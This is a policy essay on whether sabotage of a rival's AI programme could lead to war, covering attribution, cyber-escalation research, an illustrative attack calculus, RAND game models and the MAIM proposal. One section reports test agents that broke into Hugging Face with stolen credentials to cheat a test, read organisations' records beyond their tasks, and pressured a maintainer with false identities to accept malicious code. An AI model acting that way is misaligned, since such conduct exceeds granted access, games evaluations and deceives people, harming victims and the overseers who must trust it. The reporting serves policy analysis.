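| Satellite modems in Ukraine | February 2022 | Russia, May 2022 | 2½ months |

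Officials usually reach a private conclusion about who was responsible before they announce it. They may delay the announcement to consult allies or protect a source, so the time between an attack and its public attribution overstates how long the investigation takes. That interval is a better guide to how long an attacker can expect to wait for open punishment, which needs support from allies and voters.

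In an AI race, those months could matter more than they did in these cases. An attacker that expects the race to be decided within six months only has to remain unidentified until then. Sabotage that stays hidden, as Stuxnet did for about two years, gives the attacker more time because the victim cannot start looking for a culprit until it discovers the attack.

AI may help attackers mislead investigators. Hackers have long planted false clues. In 2018, Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics with software made to look like North Korea's. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, who runs a security company, says that such deceptions used to require considerable expertise, but AI can now help an attacker imitate another group's style, language and choice of servers. Tim Chang of the technology company Thales replies that AI has also made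 defenders better at analysing network traffic, though neither man offers measurements.

An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 illustrates the difficulty of attribution. In about four days, the attackers mapped 21 connected systems, broke into 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*. Many people suspected China, but Taiwan did not name a culprit when it confirmed the attack. The attackers had used publicly available software for running AI agents, which was weaker evidence of who they were than custom-made state tools would have been.

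An attacker in an AI race would find it harder to hide than the hackers in these cases did, because very few states would have both the skill and the motive to sabotage a leading AI programme. In a race between two countries, the victim would suspect its rival immediately. This also makes it easier to blame the wrong state. A third country that wanted to slow both competitors could damage one of them and leave it to retaliate against the other.

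### Intrusions that no government ordered

In 2026, AI agents began to break into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. Hugging Face suspected an AI agent when it detected an intrusion in July, but learned only the following week that OpenAI was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). OpenAI said that it had been testing its models with reduced safeguards, and that they had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to look for secret information that would help them cheat in the test.

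In July, neither company realised how long the agents had been active. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that the agents hijacked two user accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence of this probing months later. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

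Victims may not notice such intrusions. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports that an Indian government advisory of 15 October said agents belonging to unnamed AI developers had exceeded their tasks and read the records of real Indian organisations. The organisations learned of this only when the developers told them. In tests by the British AI Security Institute in July, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure does not show how often ordinary products take such actions.

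OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and they worked together to contain the intrusion. If the same agents had entered the network of a Chinese AI developer, investigators in China would have found stolen credentials, a previously unknown software flaw and a trail back to a leading American AI company, which are much the same traces that state hackers leave. The American government might have had to answer an accusation before OpenAI knew what its models had done, and Chinese officials would have had little reason to accept that the models were trying to cheat on a test.

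A government could also attack deliberately and blame a test that went wrong. Even a partly believable excuse would reduce the punishment the attacker could expect. In the middle row of the first table, if the excuse cut the chance of retaliation from 60 to 30 per cent, the punishment needed to deter an attack would double to about 78 units. The victim would encourage attacks if it accepted every such excuse, but would sometimes punish a real accident if it accepted none.

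It can be hard to say what counts as an accident. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by The Korea Times, objects to describing the July attack as the work of a rogue AI, because people chose to switch off the safeguards and told the models to look for complex ways to attack. On 16 October three American government agencies published voluntary guidance with a separate category, "control incidents", for significant actions taken without instructions from an operator or an adversary. This could help companies report accidents consistently. To convince a foreign government that an attack was an accident, a developer would probably have to show it the test instructions and the agents' full records, which would reveal much about its best models.

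### What past cyber operations led to

Most cyber operations between hostile states have not led to force. In a 2014 article, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 110 publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011, which they grouped into 45 disputes. Only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had been involved in any. Most incidents did little damage, and the victims generally showed restraint. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* draws the same conclusion from later research, including experiments in which participants facing a military crisis more often than not chose cyber options to calm it.

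In "Invisible Digital Front" (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov examined whether cyber-attacks provoked or prevented fighting in Ukraine. They compared the timing of more than 1,800 cyber-attacks and more than 26,000 military operations between 2014 and 2016, and found that cyber-attacks had no discernible effect on the level of violence. The two sides were already fighting, however, so the study provides little evidence about whether a cyber-attack could start a war.

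Even operations that did physical damage brought limited responses. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* cites Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who found only two observable escalatory operations, Stuxnet and a 2014 attack on a German steel mill. Iran responded to Stuxnet by attacking the Saudi energy company Aramco and American financial networks, the latter with minimal effect. The article argues that Stuxnet may have reduced the danger of war, since Israel was pressing for air strikes at the time. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes on the country, and American forces reportedly carried out a cyber-attack instead.

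Borghard and Lonergan (2019) explain this restraint largely by the limits of cyber weapons. A military reply is unlikely because cyber-attacks seldom do enough harm to justify one. One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers. But Israel was already exchanging fire with Hamas, and it said it had stopped the cyber-attack before the bombing.

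### What people choose in experiments

Cyber-attacks have usually done less harm than bombs, so past cases cannot show how much a country's response depends on the weapon and how much on the damage. To separate the two, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) ran survey experiments on Americans. They varied whether an attack on the United States used cyber, conventional or nuclear means and compared reactions to attacks with similar effects. Respondents were markedly less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber-attack, even when the damage was the same. Kreps and Schneider call this kind of barrier to escalation a firebreak.

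This restraint weakens when a cyber-attack kills people. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das found that Americans were far more willing to support air strikes after a cyber-attack that killed Americans than after one that caused only economic harm. Agreement between the two main political parties about who was responsible had a smaller effect, but it raised support for a wider range of responses.

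People also showed restraint when they could choose among many responses. In an experiment with 800 people recruited online, reported in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted an escalatory offensive response. In a related game, players representing China's leaders also tended to wait and gather intelligence.

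War games with more expert players suggest that an attacker's overconfidence may be more dangerous than its victim's panic. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a game with 580 players in a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams had a secret way to disrupt the enemy's nuclear command, and some knew that their own was vulnerable. Fear about their own weaknesses did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons, though teams that feared for their own command were more inclined to automate it or delegate the authority to launch. Teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much fought more aggressively against enemy forces.

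None of these participants had to live with the consequences, and members of the public do not decide whether to retaliate. The experiments are still useful because their results agree with the record of real incidents, which has different weaknesses.

### Whether restraint would survive a race for AI

Past incidents give only a rough limit on the risk that a cyber-attack will lead to force. Even if none of Valeriano and Maness's 110 incidents had done so, the risk for each incident could still be as high as about 2.7 per cent. Governments also chose those operations partly because they expected the victims to tolerate them. A government attacking to stop a rival from dominating the world might accept more damage and a higher risk of discovery.

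A government that believes its lead in AI protects the country's independence may see an operation that removes the lead as the start of a war. It may also expect further attacks, since the attacker would still have its motive. The threat is different for a company that loses customer records, which can replace its passwords and carry on.

The risk of escalation depends as much on circumstances as on motives. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber capabilities can ease tensions in some situations and make war more likely in others, so restraint in relatively calm years may not last through a serious crisis. The chapter *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict* finds that the risk is greatest when a cyber operation seems to impair a state's ability to fight, especially during a war. An attack on an AI programme could easily have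 that effect if the same data centres were also used to plan military supply or analyse satellite images.

Stuxnet is the closest precedent. Both sides considered Iran's nuclear programme vital, and Iran still replied mildly. But Iran was much weaker than the states that attacked it, and the United States or China could respond far more forcefully. Iran also responded by advancing the programme. Two days after sabotage cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons grade. A victim in an AI race might similarly drop safety tests to make up for lost time.

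A nuclear-armed victim also has reasons for restraint. A state whose lead shrinks from seven months to one is still ahead, and a war could harm it far more than the lost months. It could instead cut off the attacker's access, improve its security and retaliate quietly. The higher stakes make escalation more likely than in past cases, but not the obvious choice.

### Three attacks compared

The victim's likely response depends greatly on the method:

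| | Covert degradation | Open cyber outage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the victim knows it is under attack | After months, or never | Within hours or days | At once |
| When it can show who did it | Later still | After weeks or months | Almost at once |
| Most likely response | Repairs, more secrecy, quiet retaliation | Accusations, sanctions, a cyber-attack in return | Military retaliation |
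| Main danger | Discovery during a crisis | Deaths, or damage to military systems | A series of reprisals |

Covert degradation is the least likely of the three to provoke an immediate military response, because the victim cannot respond to an attack it has not discovered. It becomes more dangerous if the victim discovers it during a crisis. A government that learned its AI models had been faulty for months would wonder what else the intruder had altered, including its military systems, and would have little time to find out.

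The effects of an open outage depend on where it spreads. An outage confined to a few data centres is mainly a commercial loss. If the attacker cuts power to a whole district to stop the same computers, patients may die in hospitals, and Kreps and Das's results suggest that the public would then be much more willing to support air strikes. Even an accidental failure can be mistaken for an attack. On 13 November 2026, a breakdown of old equipment halted flights across the United States for hours, and people immediately suspected a cyber-attack. Khaleej Times' *US lifts nationwide airport ground stop, cites old equipment, not cyberattack* (2026) reports that officials had seen no sign of one but had ruled nothing out. It would have been much harder to respond calmly to the same breakdown during a confrontation with China.

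A missile strike would almost certainly bring a military response, because the victim would know who was responsible and would want to discourage another attack. That response need not be nuclear. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, exchanged strikes in May 2025 and stopped after four days, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukrainian drones hit its long-range bombers that June (SIPRI, 2026). SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, nevertheless expects conventional and nuclear forces to become more entangled, which would make such attacks riskier.

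A small missile strike would also achieve little, and a large one might be impossible. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker that began with missiles would therefore face near-certain military retaliation, and might delay its rival only briefly. A government that wanted to slow its rival would probably try a cyber operation first, and might consider missiles only if that failed and it believed it had almost no time left.

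## Which state would strike, and under what conditions

A government considering sabotage of its rival's AI programme has to weigh the risk of losing the race against the risk of starting a war. Leaders rarely put numbers on such a choice, but doing so shows how much the answer depends on a few beliefs, and why two governments in the same position might decide differently.

### A test for attacking

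The following inequality is an illustration of the choice, not a published model. An attack looks worthwhile if

b·s·k·L > r + e·W.

The left side is what the attack gains on average, and the right side is what it costs:

- b is the chance, as the leaders see it, that the rival will gain a decisive lead if nobody stops it.
- s is the chance that the attack works.
- k is the share of the danger that the resulting delay removes.
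- L is the loss if the rival wins.
- r is the cost of limited retaliation, such as sanctions or sabotage in return.
- e is the risk of general war that the attack adds.
- W is the cost of such a war.

A government that waits has an expected loss of b·L. A successful attack removes a fraction k of that loss, so an attack that succeeds with probability s reduces the expected loss by b·s·k·L. The fraction k is usually well below 1, because the rival can rebuild and a delay shorter than the rival's lead may achieve little.

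Suppose there is no limited retaliation (r = 0) and leaders consider a general war as bad as losing the race (W = L). The attack is then worthwhile only if it adds a risk of war smaller than b × s × k. Doubtful leaders might see a 30 per cent chance that the rival will gain a decisive lead, give the attack an even chance of working and expect the resulting delay to remove a fifth of the danger. A war risk above 3 per cent would then outweigh the gain. Convinced leaders might put the chance of a decisive lead at 80 per cent, give the attack the same chance of working and expect the delay to remove three-fifths of the danger. They would accept a war risk of up to 24 per cent.

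| Assumption | Highest war risk that doubtful leaders accept | Highest war risk that convinced leaders accept |
|---|---|---|
| No limited retaliation, and war as bad as losing | 3% | 24% |
| Limited retaliation costs a twentieth of L | They never attack | 19% |
| War is five times as bad as losing | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Both of these changes | They never attack | 3.8% |

Even mild retaliation deters the doubtful leaders, but it hardly affects the convinced ones. Doubling b, s or k doubles the left side, so all three have equal weight in the formula. Their importance depends on how far reasonable people can disagree about each. One adviser might put b at 5 per cent and another at 80. Estimates of W relative to L can vary even more. A president who thought a nuclear war a hundred times worse than coming second would accept a risk of only 0.24 per cent in the convinced leaders' case. One who believed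 that losing the race would end the country's independence might think it nearly as bad as nuclear war.

Intelligence agencies can roughly estimate s by rehearsing an attack on a copy of the rival's network, and past sanctions give some guide to r. The other two inputs are harder to estimate, because b depends on a forecast that AI developers disagree about and k depends on what both governments do after the attack. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

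Nobody can measure e either, because no government is known to have sabotaged another great power's leading AI programme. The record of past cyber incidents does not rule out a risk of about 2.7 per cent per incident, which is nearly as much as the doubtful leaders can accept. Most of those incidents were also far milder than an attack on an AI programme would be.

Errors in b, s and k also multiply. If an adviser's best guess for each is 0.4, the acceptable risk of war is 6.4 per cent. If each guess could be half or double the true value, the acceptable risk could be anything from 0.8 to 51 per cent, a range wide enough for the adviser to defend almost any decision.

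### When the rival may strike first

So far, the government has feared only decline. If it also fears that the rival is about to attack its networks, striking first has a second benefit. Let q be the chance of such an attack, and D the harm that a first strike would prevent. The test becomes

b·s·k·L + q·D > r + e·W.

If q is 10 per cent and D is 30 per cent of L, the new term adds 3 per cent of L. The doubtful leaders would then accept a war risk of 6 per cent instead of 3.

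A crisis also changes e, because e is only the risk that the attack adds. Suppose the chance of general war after an attack is 25 per cent. In calm times, when war is otherwise very unlikely, the attack adds nearly all of that 25 per cent, so the doubtful leaders reject it. In a crisis over Taiwan, they might see a 20 per cent chance of war even if they wait. The attack then adds only 5 percentage points, which is below their new limit of 6, so they would order it even though their view of AI had not changed.

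Reciprocal fear begins when the rival's leaders make the same calculation. They have reason to expect an attack whenever they think the other government considers war likely.

### Burdette and Demelash on preventive war

Burdette and Demelash examine the same considerations without a formula in their 2025 working paper for RAND. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes their four variables:

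1. The character of the expected power shift. A large, fast and lasting shift is more frightening, which raises b and L.
2. The effectiveness of different preventive strategies, which corresponds to s and k.
3. The costs of those strategies, which correspond to r and e·W.
4. How inevitable conflict with the rival seems. This includes armed conflict and also excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger. A government that expects a war anyway sees less added risk in starting one now, so e is smaller.

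In their analysis, the risk of a first cyber-attack rises if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. It rises further if they expect these changes to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash apply this framework to three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions about preventive attacks.

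One reason to think a strike is unlikely is that leaders would need to hold two beliefs that are hard to reconcile. They would have to believe that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that they could prevent this by force without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who held both "might roll the iron dice". But a rival hostile and strong enough to inspire the first belief will usually be strong enough to undermine the second, particularly if it has nuclear weapons.

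This conclusion is about military action, and it is a judgement based on scenarios, since there are no past wars over AGI to count. A covert cyber operation might pass the test where a missile strike fails, because leaders see much less risk of it leading to war. Sabotage could therefore become fairly likely even if war between the United States and China remained very unlikely.

### Why the state ahead may attack

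The state that is winning the race may have a reason to attack its rival. If it has AGI and the rival does not, it may expect to lose that advantage within months. In Copeland's theory, this combination of military dominance and expected decline is the most dangerous position.

The state ahead can have as much at stake as the state behind. In the hypothetical winner-take-most race over 100 units, a state that wins a monopoly gets 85 and its rival gets 15, while each gets 50 if they finish level. If the state behind catches up, it gains 35 units and its rival loses 35.

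The other inputs tend to make an attack more attractive to the leading state. Its leaders have seen what AGI can do, so they do not have to rely on forecasts of whether it is possible. Its AI may be better at finding ways into foreign networks, which raises s, and better at keeping the victim's hackers out, which lowers r. A delay may also be worth more to the leading state than to one with a slower programme, because the leading state can use the time to move further ahead.

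The state leading the AI race may not need to attack. If AI is speeding up its research, its lead grows anyway, and an attack only risks a war that could destroy what it has gained. Expecting a first-mover advantage to last therefore makes the state behind more inclined to attack and the state ahead less so. The leader is most tempted to attack when a monopoly seems very valuable but easy to lose, for example because spies have just stolen the leader's methods.

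America's restraint during its atomic monopoly, the closest historical case, also suggests that a leading state may hold back. But American officials doubted that their bombs would win a war. A leading state that trusted its cyber weapons to stop a rival's programme quietly would face a different choice.

### Games that end in sabotage

Philip Root's 2026 game models for RAND give a gloomier picture of relations between the United States and China. In the simplest model, the two countries each act once, at the same time, and mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own policy.

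In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country therefore gains 1 by sabotaging, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or sabotages too (2 instead of 1). So both sabotage and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

The result depends on sabotage doing little harm to the saboteur. If retaliation and lost trade reduce every saboteur's payoff by 1.5 units, sabotage brings 2.5 against a rival that holds back and 0.5 against one that also sabotages. Holding back brings 3 and 1 in the same two cases, so each country does better by holding back whatever its rival does. Treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma assumes that sabotage leaves a country better off, which a government would first have to establish.

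In Root's later models, repeated play makes the competition less stable, as do "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes. This is surprising because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating. In the invented game, if one act of sabotage leads to permanent mutual sabotage, cooperation can last as long as each country values the next round at least half as much as the current one. The later losses are then at least as large as the immediate gain of 1. In an AI race, gains from one round may carry over to the next, and a country that expects the first round to be decisive has little reason to fear later punishment.

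The option of a preemptive strike weakens cooperation because a strike could leave the rival unable to punish the attacker. Suppose the attacker has some chance of disabling its rival for good and then getting a payoff of 4 in every later round. If that chance is 25 per cent, cooperation lasts only if each country values the next round at least two-thirds as much as the current one. If it is 50 per cent, each country would have to value every future round as much as the present one. The option can weaken cooperation even if nobody uses it, because each side knows that the other might.

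Root's last extension includes dangers that threaten both countries and accumulate over time, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, or AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. These dangers can create conditions for cooperation to limit AI's spread.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reports a similar result from another RAND model. In this model, two countries cannot attack each other, and each chooses between developing AGI at a normal pace and going faster with less attention to safety. If coming first is worth more than the perceived risks of haste, both tend to go faster. If the risks seem greater, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. The country that comes second also gains something, because AGI spreads to it from the first.

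Both models treat the United States and China as single players. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the two countries also have the same information and the same beliefs about the benefits and risks. These assumptions simplify the mathematics but leave out much of the danger. A president may not know what American companies have built, and one government may believe AGI will be decisive while the other sees it as an ordinary technology.

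### Four possible attackers

We can compare differences in belief and position by giving each possible attacker its own inputs. The numbers below are guesses based on the reasons that follow, and they assume no limited retaliation. For the leader with a monopoly, b is the chance that a rival will end the monopoly, and L is what the leader would lose as a result.

| Possible attacker | b | s | k | Highest acceptable risk if war is as bad as losing | If war is five times as bad |
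|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, behind | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| United States, behind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| Leader guarding a monopoly | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 21% | 4.2% |
| Russia | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.2% |

Ranking the leading state first is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's finding, though its margin over the other states may be smaller than it looks. A country that loses a monopoly is still powerful and independent, so its leaders are more likely to think a general war would be far worse than that loss.

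**China is currently behind.** When the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, its developer admitted that it was not at the frontier, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Being behind need not frighten China. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of the capability gap matters, and that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching some threshold of superintelligence a week earlier. If China's AI stayed nearly as good, China would be unlikely to lose its power.

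China also has a good alternative to attacking, which is to copy American AI, and sabotage would disrupt that copying. An attack would also have to delay several American companies at once. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Its leaders would have more reason to attack if American AI began to improve itself visibly, if better security shut out their spies, or if they expected a war over Taiwan within weeks.

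American officials have thought of the United States as ahead in AI, so falling behind would shock them more than it would shock Chinese officials. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a scenario in which Beijing is about to build a superintelligence that improves itself. The essay suggests that Washington might then rationally threaten cyber-attacks on Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might respond similarly to a rival's bid for dominance. The comparison holds only if all three governments expect the same things from AI.

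Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, examined the American options in the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. He thinks a surprise breakthrough could put China ahead, and recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. He considers diplomacy, espionage, sabotage by infiltrators or cyber-attack, and bombing.

Stokes ranks bombing as the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. Cyber-attacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", he says in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. According to *Съветник на Обама*, on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, his reasons are that states already accept cyber-attacks to some extent as normal practice short of war, and that bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed.

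This ranking assumes that bombing adds much more risk of war than a cyber operation does. Suppose that American leaders put b at 0.8 and consider war as bad as losing. A cyber operation with s = 0.4 and k = 0.2 gains 6.4 per cent of L, or 5.4 per cent if it adds a 1 per cent risk of war. Bombing might have s = 0.7 and k = 0.4, which gains 22.4 per cent, but a 30 per cent added risk of war turns that into a loss of 7.6 per cent. Bombing is the better choice only if it adds less than a 17 per cent risk of war. Dir.bg objects that the CNAS report does not consider how China would probably respond to bombing. Without an estimate of that response, nobody can say whether the risk is above or below 17 per cent.

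The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the report "highly inflammatory" and said talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It said China would not let this "fantasy" succeed, but named no specific form of retaliation. It argued that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

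The Global Times editorial is not a statement of Chinese policy, and it makes Stokes's report sound more like a plan of attack than it is. Stokes formally recommends an exercise and stresses the danger of escalation. But Global Times pointed to the former officials at CNAS and warned that they could bring such ideas into government. A Chinese planner who agreed would raise their estimate of q, the chance of an American attack. Research that American officials see as prudent preparation may therefore give China more reason to fear a first strike, though secret planning would probably alarm Beijing more if it leaked.

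Russia would gain less from an attack than the United States or China would, because it has little chance of winning the race. Delaying only the United States would help China, and delaying both would require two successful operations. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of both succeeding would be 9 per cent. Russia might use a delay to strengthen its nuclear forces against AI-assisted attack, but the delay would have to last years.

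Russia might still attack for other reasons, such as to hurt the American economy or to make Washington suspect Beijing. Its forces showed with NotPetya that they will accept damage far beyond the intended target. Russian leaders who believed that AI would soon make their nuclear weapons useless would have a much larger L, but their weak position in AI would still keep k low.

The table also does not show how likely each situation is, so the state more willing to attack when behind is not necessarily the one more likely to attack overall. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that China is behind when AGI approaches and a 10 per cent chance that the United States is. If China would attack in 3 per cent of the cases where it is behind, and the United States in 20 per cent of the cases where it is behind, the overall chance of an attack is 2.7 per cent for China and 2 per cent for the United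 States.

### Whether disbelief keeps the peace

Many leaders may never take b seriously, because they have no concrete evidence of superintelligence or experience of dealing with it. Rendall and colleagues think this disbelief may make preventive war less likely. If b is 5 per cent, even an attack with s = 0.5 and k = 0.6 justifies a war risk of only 1.5 per cent.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that AGI on the battlefield would face many of the difficulties that already make decisive victory between great powers hard. To the extent that policymakers agree, preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely. This doubt is more durable than disbelief that AGI will arrive, because leaders could still doubt that AGI would be decisive after it had arrived.

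The evidence about what leaders believe now is mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Neither proves that American leaders expect a decisive military advantage. Trump may have been thinking mainly of markets and prestige, and the commission may have asked for more than the government believes it needs.

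A government that is sceptical because it lacks evidence could also change its mind suddenly. A convincing demonstration that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might raise b from 5 to 80 per cent within weeks, which would raise the acceptable risk of war in the example from 1.5 to 24 per cent. If the government had never prepared a cyber-attack, it might then have no operation ready that could work in time, and would have to choose between doing nothing and using something cruder, such as missiles.

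A government can also fear a cyber-attack, such as one on its power grid, without believing in superintelligence, because AI that is good at breaking into networks already exists. Disbelief in superintelligence therefore reduces the risk of preventive attack more than the risk of preemptive attack.

This puts people who advise governments in what Clark calls a trap. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them readier to attack, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that a country may become more worried as it learns more about its rival's progress. But Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who dismiss superintelligence are also likely to neglect the danger of losing control of it. Such leaders might avoid a war over AI only because they overlooked the threat from their own AI.

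## Proposals for preventing a first strike

A government considering a first strike weighs the possible gains against the possible losses, and each proposal for preventing one would change a different part of that comparison. The convinced leaders in the earlier example would have accepted a 24 per cent risk of war. The table shows how far that figure would fall if each proposal halved the factor it affects. For retaliation, it assumes the attacker would suffer a tenth of the harm that losing the race would cause.

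| Proposal | What it would change | War risk the leaders would then accept |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance | The chance that a rival gains a decisive lead | 12% |
| Protect the AI programme | The chance that an attack works | 12% |
| Make the programme quick to recover | The share of the danger that an attack removes | 12% |
| Threaten retaliation | The cost of attacking | 14% |
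| Promise restraint or share the benefits | The loss if the rival wins | 12% |

Because most of these factors multiply, halving two of them lowers the accepted risk to 6 per cent, and halving three lowers it to 3 per cent. But governments cannot adopt every proposal at once, because a threat of sabotage is credible only while sabotage is likely to work, and protection makes that less likely.

### How MAIM would work

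Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They start from the claim that sole control of a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that rivals could not rely on the owner's promises not to use it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the work of developing better AI. A recursion could also end with nobody in control of the result, so even the developer's allies would have reason to fear it. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could stop one, because the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have lax security, and few suppliers make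 the best hardware. A state that expected its rivals to wreck its project would have less reason to start it.

The threatened actions form a ladder. The lowest rungs are spying and covert sabotage, above them are open cyber-attacks, and near the top are physical strikes on data centres. A government would start low, so that its rival had a chance to stop before the damage became severe. The proposal includes several measures to keep this from turning into a war:

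- Governments would tell each other which AI projects they could not tolerate, and keep discussing the matter as the technology changed.
- They would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival saw preparations for a bid for dominance.
- They would let each other check where AI chips are, and inspect data centres with the help of AI.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics apply the wrong standard when they ask whether the victim could retaliate or identify the saboteur. A company would fear losing its work even if it never learned who was responsible.

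Mazarr thinks MAIM is more dangerous than Cold War deterrence. In the Cold War, neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, which gave both a reason to wait. Under MAIM, each side has to remain able and ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM would be temporary, but they hope it would hold for some years, until governments could rely on verification.

### Whether MAIM describes the world or a goal

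Two claims are easily confused here. One is that fear of sabotage will restrain AI development whatever anyone recommends. The other is that governments should encourage this. Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, separates them and breaks the first into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this a probability of about 70 per cent.
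2. China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying Delaney's three estimates gives about 25 per cent. The result would be 11 per cent if each estimate were 15 percentage points too high, and 48 per cent if each were 15 points too low. The steps also affect each other. China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, and an American government that expected to back down might never race openly.

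This makes the first claim hard to test. If no country attempts a recursion and nobody sabotages anything, MAIM may be working, or governments may not believe in superintelligence. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing expects a single moment of decisive defeat, which favours the second explanation.

Whether to encourage MAIM depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Delaney compares a nuclear war that began with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American victory in the race. How people rank these outcomes will depend on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how much they would value a future in which China shared power, and how likely they think researchers are to learn to make a superintelligence do what people intend. Someone who thinks learning this is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one.

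The two rankings lead to opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM would build data centres in remote places, away from military sites, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. They would also keep security somewhat below the highest level, so that rivals could monitor a project and stop it without using missiles. A supporter of an American victory would harden data centres and promise severe retaliation. Both could support research on verification, which would keep an agreement possible.

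### Objections to MAIM and the replies

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but there is no agreed threshold at which AI development would justify an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list a clear threshold as one of seven features of nuclear deterrence that AI lacks or may lack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable threshold, and that a vague threat can deter. For example, American generals have hinted that they might answer a very destructive cyber-attack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat.

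The comparison with an attack on the power grid supports Hendrycks and Khoja's case less than they suggest. Everyone would notice if a cyber-attack shut down the American grid, even if nobody knew in advance how long a blackout had to last to trigger a response. AI's share of a company's research might rise from 20 to 90 per cent over several years, and no outsider would see it pass a particular figure. Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that a limited act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. The rival would have to recognise the sabotage and understand the reason for it, so the act would have to be more open than the covert methods on the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder.

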